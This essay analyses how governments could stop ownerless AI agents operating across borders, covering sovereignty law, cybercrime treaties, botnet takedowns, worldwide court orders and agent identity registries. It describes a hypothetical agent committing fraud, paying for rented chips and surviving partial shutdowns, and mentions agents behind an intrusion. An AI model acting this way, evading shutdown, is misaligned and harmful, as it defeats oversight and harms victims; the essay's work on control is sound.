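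In 2021, more than 65% of North Korea's stolen cryptocurrency passed through mixers, and the money helps pay for its missile and nuclear weapons programmes. Defenders of mixers answer that the police can still arrest launderers and stop them at exchanges. That often works against human criminals, though slowly.

Ownerless agents weaken the case for neutrality towards transactions, because neutrality makes most sense when each transaction has a person behind it who can later face a judge. A defender of neutrality can reply that courts can still act against the hosts, exchanges and issuers, which are people and companies. This works as long as agents need them, and today's agents do.

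The evidence from Tornado Cash favours leaving the base layer neutral for now. When some operators excluded its transactions from their blocks, the transactions were delayed by seconds or minutes. A filter strict enough to stop an agent would require nearly every operator to enforce one government's list on users worldwide. Freezing an agent's wallet or unplugging its machine is more effective and affects only that target. The argument would change if agents could earn, spend and rent machines entirely in currencies without an issuer, from hosts who never needed to use an exchange. Officials could then act only on the machines.

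## Stopping an agent that runs in several countries

A judge in Virginia can order a cloud company there to switch off a machine, but has no authority over a private owner in Brazil who rents out a spare chip. Under international law, a country may often apply its criminal law to events abroad, for example when a foreign hacker steals from its citizens, but its officials may not arrest people or search or seize property in another country unless that country consents or a treaty allows it.

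The classic statement of this rule is in the *Lotus* case of 1927, which concerned a collision at sea between a French steamer and a Turkish ship. The Permanent Court of International Justice let Turkey prosecute the French officer, who had come ashore there. But it held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless some rule permits it, so Turkish police could not have gone to Marseille to arrest him.

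### Whether a remote command breaks the rule

Police who crossed a border and unplugged a server would clearly break this rule. Governments disagree about whether police would also break it by sending a command from their own country that has the same result.

Stopping a program on a computer in another country is more intrusive than copying its files, because it changes what the computer does. Even copying files has led to a dispute. In 2000 the FBI lured two Russian hackers to Seattle with a fake job interview, recorded their passwords and used them to download files from computers in Russia without asking the Russian authorities. An American judge let prosecutors use the files. Russia's security service opened a criminal case against one of the FBI agents for hacking.

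The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), by a group of international lawyers, treats a cyber operation as a breach of sovereignty if it causes physical damage or a loss of functionality in another state. The group could not agree whether milder effects count, and halting one program while the rest of the machine works normally is one of those disputed cases. France said in 2019 that an intrusion with effects on French territory can breach its sovereignty, and the African Union's members went further in 2024 by objecting to any unauthorized access. The British government regards sovereignty as a principle but not a separate rule against cyber operations, so it considers them unlawful only if they break some other rule, such as the ban on coercive intervention. The United States holds that remote operations on foreign computers do not automatically break international law.

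Even on the British view, police who stop a program abroad are enforcing their law there, and the Tallinn Manual states that this needs consent or another legal basis. A military or intelligence agency could more easily describe the same shutdown command as national defence, which gives governments an unfortunate incentive to assign the job to agencies that don't need a judge's warrant.

Sometimes investigators cannot ask a foreign government for consent because they don't know which country the machine is in. Since 2019 Dutch law has let police break into a computer whose location they cannot establish, and the American rule on remote warrants has a similar provision for computers whose location has been concealed. Under both, it is possible that officers may enter a foreign machine by accident. Once they learn where it is, not knowing its location no longer justifies the access, and they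 should contact that country's government.

### Necessity and countermeasures

A government that stops a program abroad without consent might admit the breach but argue that the circumstances excused it. The plea of necessity could not excuse destroying foreign power grids, but it is much easier to apply to halting one program on one rented chip, which would hardly damage the other state's essential interests. The other requirements are harder to meet, because the plea does not cover a minor danger or one that a phone call to the other government might avert. An agent that was shutting down hospitals could meet them, but the example agent, which takes a few hundred dollars a day, could not.

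A state can plead necessity even when the other state has done nothing wrong, which suits an agent that no government launched. Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful steps that a state may take to push another state back into compliance with its obligations, and they are available only if that state has done something wrong. An ownerless agent's attacks are not acts of the country hosting its server, so to use countermeasures the victim state would have to accuse that country of failing to prevent them.

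There is some basis for accusing a state of breaking international law if it knowingly lets an agent on its territory violate other states' rights. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for such acts. France, Germany and the Netherlands accept that this duty applies online. In 2015, a UN group of government experts included a similar expectation in its voluntary norms. The United States and Britain have not accepted such a duty as binding in cyberspace.

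Where the duty applies, the victim state would normally have to tell the other government about the agent, ask it to act and warn of the countermeasure, though it can skip the warning in urgent cases. The countermeasure must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. Pausing a program or saving a copy before deleting it could meet those conditions. Switching off the agent is still an imperfect countermeasure, because it does what the other state should have done instead of pressing that state to act.

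Gruetzemacher expects that dealing with an AI system entrenched around the world will require countries either to coordinate or to violate other nations' sovereignty unilaterally. The legal excuses for such violations are narrow, so officials should try hard to coordinate.

### What treaties let one state ask of another

The Budapest Convention of 2001 is the main treaty on computer crime. It has about 80 parties, including the United States, Japan, Brazil and most of Europe, but not Russia or China. Each party must keep a contact point that other parties can reach at any hour. Contact points give technical advice, arrange for data to be preserved, help collect evidence and locate suspects, but the treaty does not list halting a system among their duties.

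Preservation can be quick, and most parties will order it even if the conduct isn't a crime under their own law. It requires a host to keep data for at least 60 days while the requesting state prepares a formal request, but it doesn't stop the agent. The formal request, for mutual legal assistance, is far slower. A 2013 UN study found a median response time of about 150 days, five times as long as the example agent's reserve lasts.

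The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime gives states an indirect way to stop a program. Article 31 lets one party ask another to search a computer on its territory and to "seize or similarly secure" the data there. Under Article 19, which sets out the search powers each party must give its own police, securing data includes making it inaccessible or removing it. The convention's explanatory report gives computer viruses as an example of data that police might treat this way. A state could therefore ask another to seize the server, or to copy the agent's files and remove them, which would stop the agent. The requested state would decide how to do this under its own law, and would not have to act until an investigation justified a search.

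These requests must also be for investigating a crime or collecting evidence of one. Investigators may find that no human meant to break the law, the same problem that weakens John Doe suits and forfeitures. A foreign prosecutor could then properly refuse to search an innocent person's house for a machine that nobody has used to commit a crime.

A second protocol to the convention, opened for signature in 2022, would speed up the handover of data in emergencies. It defines an emergency as a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety, so the example agent's fraud would not qualify. The protocol needs five ratifications to take effect, and after three years only Japan and Serbia had ratified it.

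The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, is open to every state and copies much of the Budapest model, including the contact points. It also provides for cooperation in confiscating equipment used in a crime, which is another indirect way to stop an agent. But Article 5 protects sovereignty, and the convention gives no state the right to exercise its powers on another's territory. More than 70 states signed at the October 2025 ceremony in Hanoi or soon after, but the United States did not sign at the ceremony. The convention takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification, and in early 2026 it was still far short of that number. The UN's convention on organized crime took nearly three years to reach 40 ratifications.

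| Instrument | What one state can ask another to do | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention | Preserve data quickly; later, search a computer and seize or secure what is on it | About 80 parties |
| Its second protocol | Hand over data quickly when somebody's life or safety is at risk | Nobody until five states ratify |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Much the same as Budapest, plus confiscating equipment | Nobody until 90 days after the 40th ratification |
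| EU regulation on freezing orders (2018) | Freeze property connected to a crime, including equipment | All EU members except Denmark and Ireland |

The EU regulation is the strongest of these because a member state must generally carry out another's order. In urgent cases the state receiving the order has 48 hours to decide and another 48 to act, so a German order could take a server in Spain out of use within four days. But the regulation treats the server as property that a court may later confiscate, so it too depends on a suspected crime.

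None of the four instruments provides for a request simply to halt a running system, and governments have reasons to be careful about adding one. Human rights groups already criticize the UN convention because it requires cooperation on any offence that carries at least four years in prison, which in some countries includes criticizing the government. If states had a duty to halt software on request, such a government could ask others to shut down an exile's news service. A safer clause would cover only specified conduct, such as software breaking into computers or copying itself onto them without permission, and would let the requested state refuse.

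### Emotet, 2021

Police have stopped harmful software across many countries by combining national powers. Emotet was a botnet that criminals rented out to install ransomware and other programs on victims' computers. In January 2021, authorities in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, Britain, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine took over its servers, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, coordinated the operation with Europol, its police counterpart. Britain's National Crime Agency said the operation took about 700 control servers offline (WeLiveSecurity, 2021).

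Preparing the takedown of the Emotet malware network took far longer than carrying it out. German investigators had been pursuing Emotet since August 2018, about 29 months earlier, according to BornCity's *German BKA initiate a takedown of Emotet malware infrastructure* (2021). Police said "simultaneous action in all the countries concerned was necessary" to dismantle the network and prevent its reconstruction, according to Vumetric's *International Action Targets Emotet Crimeware* (2021). If one country had seized its servers early, the operators could have moved their work to servers in the others.

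Each police force worked within its own law, and the differences between those laws mattered. According to CyberScoop's *FBI leaned on Dutch cops’ hacking in Emotet disruption*, American agents could not reach Emotet's infrastructure on their own, and the decisive step came when Dutch police used their hacking powers to get inside it. Foreign officers replaced the malware on servers in their own territory with a police-written file. Infected computers downloaded that file during a routine Emotet update, and it cut them off from the botnet's operators. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* adds that the file did not remove other malware that Emotet had already installed.

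The method did not require breaking into any victim's computer, but it still changed computers in countries that had no part in the operation. Investigators had found about 1.6 million infected addresses, only some 45,000 of them in the United States. In the Coreflood case, by contrast, the American judge had limited the stop command to computers that officials reasonably believed were in the United States. On the strictest view of sovereignty, distributing the Emotet file broke international law in many countries. No affected government appears to have objected publicly, perhaps because the file benefited them. Their silence suggests that states will tolerate a remote measure that only removes something harmful, but a state that objects is not bound by other states' tolerance.

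The FBI used notice instead of force to deal with the machines that served the botnet. It told more than 20 American hosting companies about compromised addresses on their networks, and its officers abroad alerted authorities in more than 50 countries to hundreds more. This required no treaty on halting software. A similar notice about an AI agent could list machines, wallets and a fingerprint of its files.

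Police set the Emotet botnet to uninstall itself on 25 April 2021. On 14 November another botnet, TrickBot, began installing a new version of Emotet on computers it controlled, according to Bitsight's *Emotet Botnet Rises Again*. By early 2022 the revived network had about 130,000 infected computers in 179 countries, The Hacker News (2022) reported, roughly 8% of the earlier 1.6 million. Ukrainian police had arrested two people who ran Emotet's infrastructure, but others were free to rebuild it.

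The operation therefore gave victims several months of relief and left a much smaller botnet. An ownerless agent might be easier to eliminate because it may have no gang to rebuild it, but the ability of a surviving copy to do the rebuilding itself would make the task harder. Investigators would also not have 29 months to prepare, as they did for this operation.

### Operation Endgame

European and North American police have since made such operations a standing programme called Operation Endgame. It began in 2024, and Eurojust had been helping prosecutors exchange information since 2022, according to Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026). During one week in June 2026 the participants disabled 326 servers and 142 domains connected to three kinds of malware, including the password stealer StealC. In November police from Bulgaria, Canada, Denmark, Germany, Moldova, the Netherlands,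 Poland, Britain and the United States seized another 235 servers and 257 domains, according to Otto's *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (2026).

Police had acted against StealC in June, yet 102 of the servers they seized in November belonged to it. Either its operators had rebuilt or the police had missed those machines the first time. Another program, DanaBot, resurfaced after an earlier phase of the operation, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*. A standing programme lets the same officers strike again within months without building a new coalition each time.

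Authorities can sometimes disrupt a botnet that has no central servers. On 31 August 2026, authorities in Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania and the United States disrupted Sality by redirecting the traffic of its infected machines, which communicate directly with each other. The effort took years, and the network once gave its operator access to as many as a million machines, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). As with Gameover Zeus, redirecting traffic would do little to stop an agent that needs no orders.

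### Court orders with worldwide effect

A court can sometimes achieve a result abroad by giving an order to a company that operates in many countries. Canada's Supreme Court approved this in *Google v. Equustek* (2017). Equustek made networking equipment in British Columbia, and a distributor called Datalink had been selling copies based on its trade secrets. Datalink ignored court orders, left the province and kept selling online from an unknown location. Google removed 345 of Datalink's web pages from google.ca, but Datalink moved its goods to new pages, and foreign versions of the search engine still listed them all. A judge then ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its results worldwide, and the Supreme Court upheld the order by seven votes to two.

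The majority reasoned that the internet has no borders, so an order limited to Canada would not have stopped the harm. It added that Google could ask for the order to be changed if compliance would break another country's law. The dissenters objected that the order was permanent in effect, that Google had done nothing wrong, and that nobody had shown the order would work.

Google then went to a federal court in California, which ruled that the order could not be enforced in the United States because American law protects search engines from liability for other people's content. The Canadian judge kept the order in place anyway, because complying with it would not make Google break American law. Both rulings could stand only because Google had a business in Canada that it wanted to keep.

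The EU's Court of Justice reached a narrower result in *Google v. CNIL* (2019). The CNIL, France's data protection regulator, had fined Google €100,000 for removing links about people only from its European sites. The court held that EU law requires removal only on the versions for EU countries, along with measures that seriously discourage users there from finding the links elsewhere. It noted that other countries may weigh privacy against access to information differently. But EU law did not forbid worldwide removal, and national authorities could still order it after weighing those interests themselves. A week and a half later, the same court held that EU law also allows worldwide orders against defamatory posts on Facebook, within the limits of international law.

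The two cases differ more on when a court should act than on what it can do. *CNIL* concerned lawful information that people elsewhere might want to read, whereas *Equustek* concerned a seller, Datalink, that exploited a rival's trade secrets and defied court orders. *Equustek* is the closer precedent for a fraudulent agent, since few countries protect a right to commit fraud. Datalink's operators had also vanished, like the agent's creator, and only a third party could act.

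An order of this kind could require a cloud company to close the agent's accounts in all its data centres, or a stablecoin issuer to freeze the agent's tokens wherever it is running. The company's staff would carry out the order on systems they already control. The June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models likewise took effect worldwide without any American official acting abroad. Such an order works only if the company controls what it is told to stop, and no company controls a decentralized market for chips.

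### Alerts and hotlines

Governments could act faster against an agent running in several countries if they told each other about it sooner. On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call. Its text, which the Government of the Netherlands published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), describes rapid alert systems as essential and supports sharing timely information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents" among companies and governments. It commits the signatories only to exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

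Developers also promised to be able to halt their models, including those still in training or used only in-house, but limited this to operations "within their control". The promise would cover a test like OpenAI's in July but not a copy of an open-weight model on a stranger's machine. SB 1047's final text has a similar limit.

Early reports listed six governments and ten companies as signatories of the AI safety declaration. The Dutch government's list has nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. This is consistent with Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), which reported that the declaration remained open to new signatories. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the talks (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*,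 2026). The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak.

The alerts could still be valuable. Hugging Face and OpenAI both signed, and in July OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. If Hugging Face had been able to send the attackers' technical traces to every major developer on 16 July, OpenAI might have recognized its own server name days earlier. But an alert would not have identified an owner if the agent had none, or given any government new powers.

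The United States and China are building a separate channel. After a September 2026 summit in Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI. China's State Council confirmed it as a channel for "AI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described it as still under development. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis.

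The planned channel would cover serious incidents involving each country's models, so an ownerless agent might be hard to classify. If it ran a Chinese open-weight model on machines in Texas for a creator nobody could identify, each government could reasonably regard it as the other's problem. A better rule would make the country where the machines are responsible for the first response, since its police are the ones who can lawfully act there.

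At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). These proposals mostly concern how companies build and test models. A framework could also include a duty to answer a request about a runaway agent within hours, but his proposals, as reported, do not include one.

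### The example agent's three countries

The example agent rents eight chips, some from a US cloud company and the rest from private owners in three countries. Suppose that four are in the United States, two in the Netherlands, one in Brazil, and one in a country whose government ignores requests. Each chip costs $48 a day. Suppose also that the agent still has its full $11,520 reserve, earns nothing more, and rents no replacements. The table shows what happens if officials stop the chips one country at a time.

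| Chips stopped so far | Legal route for the latest step | Rent per day | The reserve then lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $384 | 30 days |
| The four US chips | A John Doe order, or the company's own terms | $192 | 60 days |
| The two Dutch chips as well | A request under the Budapest Convention, then a Dutch warrant | $96 | 120 days |
| The Brazilian chip as well | The same request to Brazil | $48 | 240 days |

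Successful requests leave the agent smaller but able to last eight times as long. In practice it would also rent new chips as soon as it lost the old ones. Officials should instead follow the Emotet pattern: use the contact points to preserve evidence quietly in the Netherlands and Brazil, agree on a time, and act in all three cooperative countries at once. Private owners who are told what their machines are doing may unplug them, which requires no treaty.

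Freezing the agent's money can stop it in a country that won't cooperate. If the stablecoin issuer freezes the agent's wallet just before the other countries shut off their chips, the owner of the remaining machine stops getting paid and, with daily billing, should be able to rent it to another customer within a day. The issuer acts on its own token contract, so nobody exercises power on the uncooperative state's territory. The freeze fails if the agent holds ether or soon earns some. One chip rents for only $48 a day, which a fraud bringing in $100 a day would more than cover.

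Officials could also pay the owner to switch the machine off. For one chip, this would cost little more than the $1,440 a month that the agent pays. Officials should think carefully before telling the uncooperative government exactly where the machine is, since that government might seize the agent's stolen passwords and use them.

The last resort would be to break into the owner's computer and delete the agent, but most governments would consider that unlawful here. The fraud is too small to support a plea of necessity, and probably too small for the other government's inaction to count as a breach that would justify a countermeasure. The officers involved could face charges in the other country, as the FBI agent did in Russia. If the remaining copy began attacking hospitals and the government kept ignoring warnings, the legal case for a remote stop would be much stronger, but the officers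 would still need a way into the machine.

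## Requiring every agent to be traceable to a responsible person

Freezing wallets, obtaining search warrants and asking foreign police for help are all responses to an agent that has already lost its owner. Legislators could instead try to prevent this by requiring each agent to have a responsible person whom officials can find. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares this to car registration. A plate identifies the car, a register connects the plate to a person, and the police can pull over a car without a plate.

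A rule for tracing AI agents would need three parts: an identifier attached to the agent, a verified person behind the identifier, and somebody who refuses to serve an agent that lacks either. If nobody verifies the person, the identifier may lead investigators to an invented name. People who want to hide will leave the identifier off unless agents without one are refused service. Refusing service is also the only part that can affect an agent whose creator ignored the law from the start.

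### What an identifier would contain

The proposal for agent identifiers goes back at least to *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), which also suggested attaching an "agent card" of further information. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) worked out a design in which each ID belongs to one instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session or one running agent. The design identifies instances rather than models because two copies of the same model can have different users and behave very differently. An ID consists of a unique string and linked information, such as earlier incidents, the system's safety documentation, and the IDs of any agents that created this instance or that it created.

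Anyone relying on an ID has to guard against cheating. Ordinary encrypted connections prevent an attacker from altering the ID on its way to the recipient, and digital signatures prevent an attacker from forging one in a company's name. To prevent an attacker from copying a genuine ID onto a different agent, the issuer has to bind the ID cryptographically to what the agent sends.

In one of Chan and colleagues' scenarios, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent creates helper agents through several AI companies. The phone company records each helper's ID. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the helpers to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably trace the calls through internet addresses as well, so the IDs might only save time. Tracing by ID fails if the user runs the agents privately without IDs,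 unless the phone company refuses callers that have none.

The 2025 paper adds "identity binding", which means verifying a person's identity and linking it to the agent. The person's name need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and disclose it when there is a legal reason, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. Chan and colleagues also propose separate channels for agents' traffic, which a website could close during an outbreak of self-copying software while still serving people.

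In 2024, Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments with IDs, mainly for large payments and for contacting people. Agents without IDs would still get service, perhaps at a slower rate. That caution is sensible for an untried system, but such a limited scheme would hardly hinder an ownerless agent that needs only a few hundred dollars a day. IDs also do little against break-ins, since an agent can break into a computer without presenting one.

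### Standards for agent identity

A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that these frameworks were still at an early stage and that it was too soon to know whether they would work at scale.

Standards bodies have since taken up the problem. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on standards for AI agents. It also published a concept paper on how organizations could give agents identities and permissions. NIST's standards are voluntary, and the concept paper mainly concerns companies that want to control their own agents. Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards, are working on a way for bots to sign their requests to websites. A site could then check which company sent an agent and refuse unsigned requests.

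Companies that sell agents have good commercial reasons to adopt such signatures, but people who want to launch an agent and disappear do not. Some legal scholars therefore want to make identification mandatory. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes requiring agents to register and requiring the businesses they deal with to verify the registration without seeing the name of the person behind the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes Kevin Werbach's proposal for several tiers of registration modelled on corporate law, with the basic tier giving each agent a unique identifier.

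Any law requiring agents to be traceable has to define what counts as one agent, which is difficult when software can copy itself. This is much less of a problem for tracing agents than for punishing them, because each copy can carry its own identifier and all the identifiers can lead to the same person.

### ERC-8004, an identity without a human

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. It launched on Ethereum in January 2026 and now has far more entries than any government scheme. But it can identify an agent without naming any human.

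Registration creates a numbered token in the registering wallet. The token can point to a file that lists what the agent does and how to contact it, and the registry entry records where to pay it. A second registry collects reviews, and a third is meant to hold independent checks of the agent's work. The wallet's owner can sell the token, and the agent's identity with it. Anyone can register, and since a program can create its own wallet, an agent can register itself.

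*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the agent registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and found about 173,000 registrations, most of them placeholders. Only about 7% had a valid file with a live service address (3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base). On Ethereum, the top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the registered agents.

The reviews were also unreliable. Posting one cost about 0.3 to 5.5 cents, and Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as coordinated fake identities. On Base, removing their reviews left 87% of the rated agents with no valid review. A good reputation on these registries therefore can't substitute for a known owner.

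The number of registrations has kept growing. A later revision of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) counted 530,266 registrations from 321,100 addresses on 16 blockchains by 1 September 2026. Some appeared to come from people trying to qualify for free tokens. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should link its operator, software version, wallet's authority, permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. An ERC-8004 file can include an operator's name, but nobody has to provide or check it.

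Xu sees the absence of a human sponsor as an advantage and wants agents to issue their own identities so that they can trade without one, partly because people could not supervise millions of agents by hand. A registry built for that purpose may help customers find an agent again, but it does not identify anyone a court could summon. If the example agent registered, investigators would learn its wallet address, which they could already get from its victims' payments.

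### What governments require so far

China has gone furthest toward making agents traceable. Three government bodies issued guidelines on agents in May 2026 (Xinhua, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents*, 2026). An official listed unauthorized actions and loss of control among the risks (Cyberspace Administration of China, *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development*, 2026). In June the market regulator released seven standards for connecting agents, including a single identity system for all agents (Cao, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, 2026).

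Officials had issued just over 2,000 identity codes to agents in key industries by late July, according to 蔡 (2026), in *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布*. But the standards are only guidance, so developers can legally ignore them. In November, 20 Chinese organizations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a pact that promises verification systems for agents, but it is also voluntary, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026).

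Two other Chinese measures put duties on companies. A ministry notice of 6 November tightens the approval process for phones, tablets and wearable devices that come with an agent installed. It calls for risk assessments and better testing, according to 赵 (2026), in *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*. The notice does not cover programs on rented servers.

The other measure, a draft revision of China's rules for online services, would matter more for ownerless agents. *《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (卢, 2026) contains the text, which was open for comment until 2 August. Companies that provide internet access, online services or domain names would have to verify each customer's real identity and refuse anyone who withheld it. Internet providers could not serve an address registered under a false name. Online services would also have to recheck accounts from time to time, and could freeze or close any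 left unused for six months. Wang Limei, a law professor quoted in 央视新闻's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), noted that online services now include agents.

The draft doesn't require an agent to carry an identifier, but the customer's name would serve much the same purpose. The six-month rule would miss an ownerless agent because the agent uses its accounts constantly. The rechecks could catch one if they require a response from a living person, not just a code sent to an inbox that the agent reads.

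The EU's AI Act requires providers of certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, lending and policing, to register themselves and their systems in an EU database. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but in 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that the registry does not cover agents outside the listed uses, and most agents probably fall outside them. Each entry also identifies the company that supplies a product, not the person running a particular copy.

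Singapore published a non-binding governance framework for agents in January 2026. HKU's *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见- Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) calls it a bottom-up approach, in contrast to China's top-down one.

According to Perez, US state laws on AI require reporting, assessment or disclosure. Since 2019, California has required anyone who uses a bot to mislead people in order to sell something or sway a vote to disclose that it is a bot, but it doesn't require them to disclose who runs it. Idaho and Utah have barred AI systems from becoming legal persons, which prevents an agent from being its own responsible person but doesn't make anyone else responsible for it.

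| Measure | Status | Who must act | Whom it would identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese agent identity standards | Guidance, 2026 | Nobody | The agents that take part |
| Chinese notice on devices | Issued November 2026 | Makers of devices with built-in agents | The device maker |
| Chinese rules for online services | Draft, July 2026 | Internet, online and domain-name companies | The customer |
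| EU database | Law | Providers of listed high-risk systems | The provider |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary, 2026 | Nobody | Whomever the deploying company chooses |
| California's bot law | In force | People who use bots to mislead buyers or voters | Nobody |
| US cloud-customer rule | Proposed in 2024 | US cloud companies | Foreign customers |

### Identity checks on cloud customers

The US proposal in the last row came closest to addressing the problem of an agent running on rented machines. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers, mainly to stop hackers from renting American servers under false names. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a requirement to report foreigners who trained very capable models.

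In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required cloud companies to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP addresses, and to verify the customer's identity. The companies would also have had to make their foreign resellers do the same. The department could have restricted customers or whole countries with a record of abuse.

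The Commerce Department had not finished the rule when Biden left office. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back, in January 2025, but left his own 2021 order in place, so the department kept a legal basis for the identity checks.

Even a finished rule would have left a gap, because it covered only foreign customers. A cloud company would have needed some way to tell who was foreign, but not full records on a programmer in Ohio who had set up an agent and then died. Heim and colleagues suggested extending the checks to Americans, but only to those who use enough computing power to develop the most advanced models. Like SB 1047's rule for cluster operators, their proposal would miss an agent running on eight rented chips.

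A threshold for identity checks based on anonymity would work better for ownerless agents than one based on customer size. A rule could require checks only for customers who pay in cryptocurrency and give just an email address, since even a small customer who pays by company card is already traceable through the bank. This would affect far fewer people than checking every customer, but it would seriously hurt firms that specialize in anonymous hosting.

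### Evidence from ships, drones and companies

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, every ship should have the nationality of one state, which keeps a register of its ships. Article 110 lets a warship of any state board a ship on the high seas if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that it has no nationality, without having to show that it has done any harm. A similar rule for agents would let a host or the police suspend a program only because no one took responsibility for it. This would avoid the arguments about criminal intent that weaken court orders and forfeitures.

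The right to board a ship is only a right to check it, however, and states disagree about what they may do next. US law treats a stateless ship carrying drugs as subject to US jurisdiction, while other governments want some further connection to the case. In September 2025, French forces boarded the Boracay, a tanker linked to Russia's oil trade that had falsely claimed to be registered in Benin. France prosecuted the captain, but the ship sailed on within about a week.

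False flags have also become common despite the rule. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air counted 113 ships carrying Russian oil that had flown a false flag in the first nine months of 2025. Other owners register openly in countries that ask few questions and compete for the fees. The convention requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but governments rarely enforce it. Registries for agents would face the same competition, and an agent can change registries faster than a ship can.

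Ships are easier to trace than AI agents in one respect, because most large ships carry a number that stays with the hull through every change of name, flag and owner. But anyone who copies an agent can leave out its identifier, and the copy works just as well.

Since March 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has enforced a rule requiring most drones in the United States to broadcast an identifying number, their own position and that of the operator or take-off point. Anyone nearby can receive the signal, but only officials can match the number to an owner. In June 2024 Congress's auditors found that many local police forces knew little about the system and that the FAA had not finished the tool for looking up owners. A register of AI agents would also be of little use until the people who need it could search it quickly, and they would have less time because agents act faster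 than drones.

Company registers offer the best evidence on verification. Britain began requiring companies to name the people who control them in 2016, but for years nobody checked the answers. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness found about 4,000 of these people listed as under the age of two. Britain did not make identity checks compulsory for new directors and owners until November 2025. The United States began collecting owners' names in 2024, then exempted all domestic companies in March 2025, which cut the number required to report from about 32 million to around 12,000.

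In the early 2010s, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested the third link, refusal, by posing as customers and emailing about 3,700 firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients. Of the replies, 48% did not ask for the proper identity documents and 22% asked for none. If computer hosts behaved the same way and each decided independently, an agent that received replies from ten of them would have a 92% chance of finding at least one that asked for no documents (1 − 0.78^10 ≈ 0.92). Hosts may be stricter or laxer than those firms, but an agent needs only one lax host to survive, so supervising the hosts matters more than perfecting the identifier.

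### Privacy and anonymous speech

Identity checks create records that governments can misuse and thieves can steal. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people's safety and discourage whistleblowers. A long-running personal agent would leave a detailed record of its user's life if every business it dealt with recorded its ID. The US Supreme Court has protected anonymous political leaflets, and a rule requiring people to identify themselves before an agent could publish anything could be challenged on the same grounds.

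South Korea tried a similar requirement for people in 2007, when it began making users of large websites verify their identity before posting. In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of two popular services. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down the following year, partly because it had little evident effect on abusive posts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that opening registers of company owners to the general public violated owners' privacy.

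Defenders of tracing can answer much of this by narrowing the rule. It could require a registered person only for agents that rent computers, take strangers' money or telephone them, and exempt those that only draft letters for their users. The intermediary could keep the name sealed until a court ordered its release. But this reply depends on trusting the courts and the intermediary, and it offers no reassurance in a country where criticizing the government is a crime. The provisions in China's draft rules that would expose an agent's owner would expose a dissident just as easily.

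### Front men and careless verifiers

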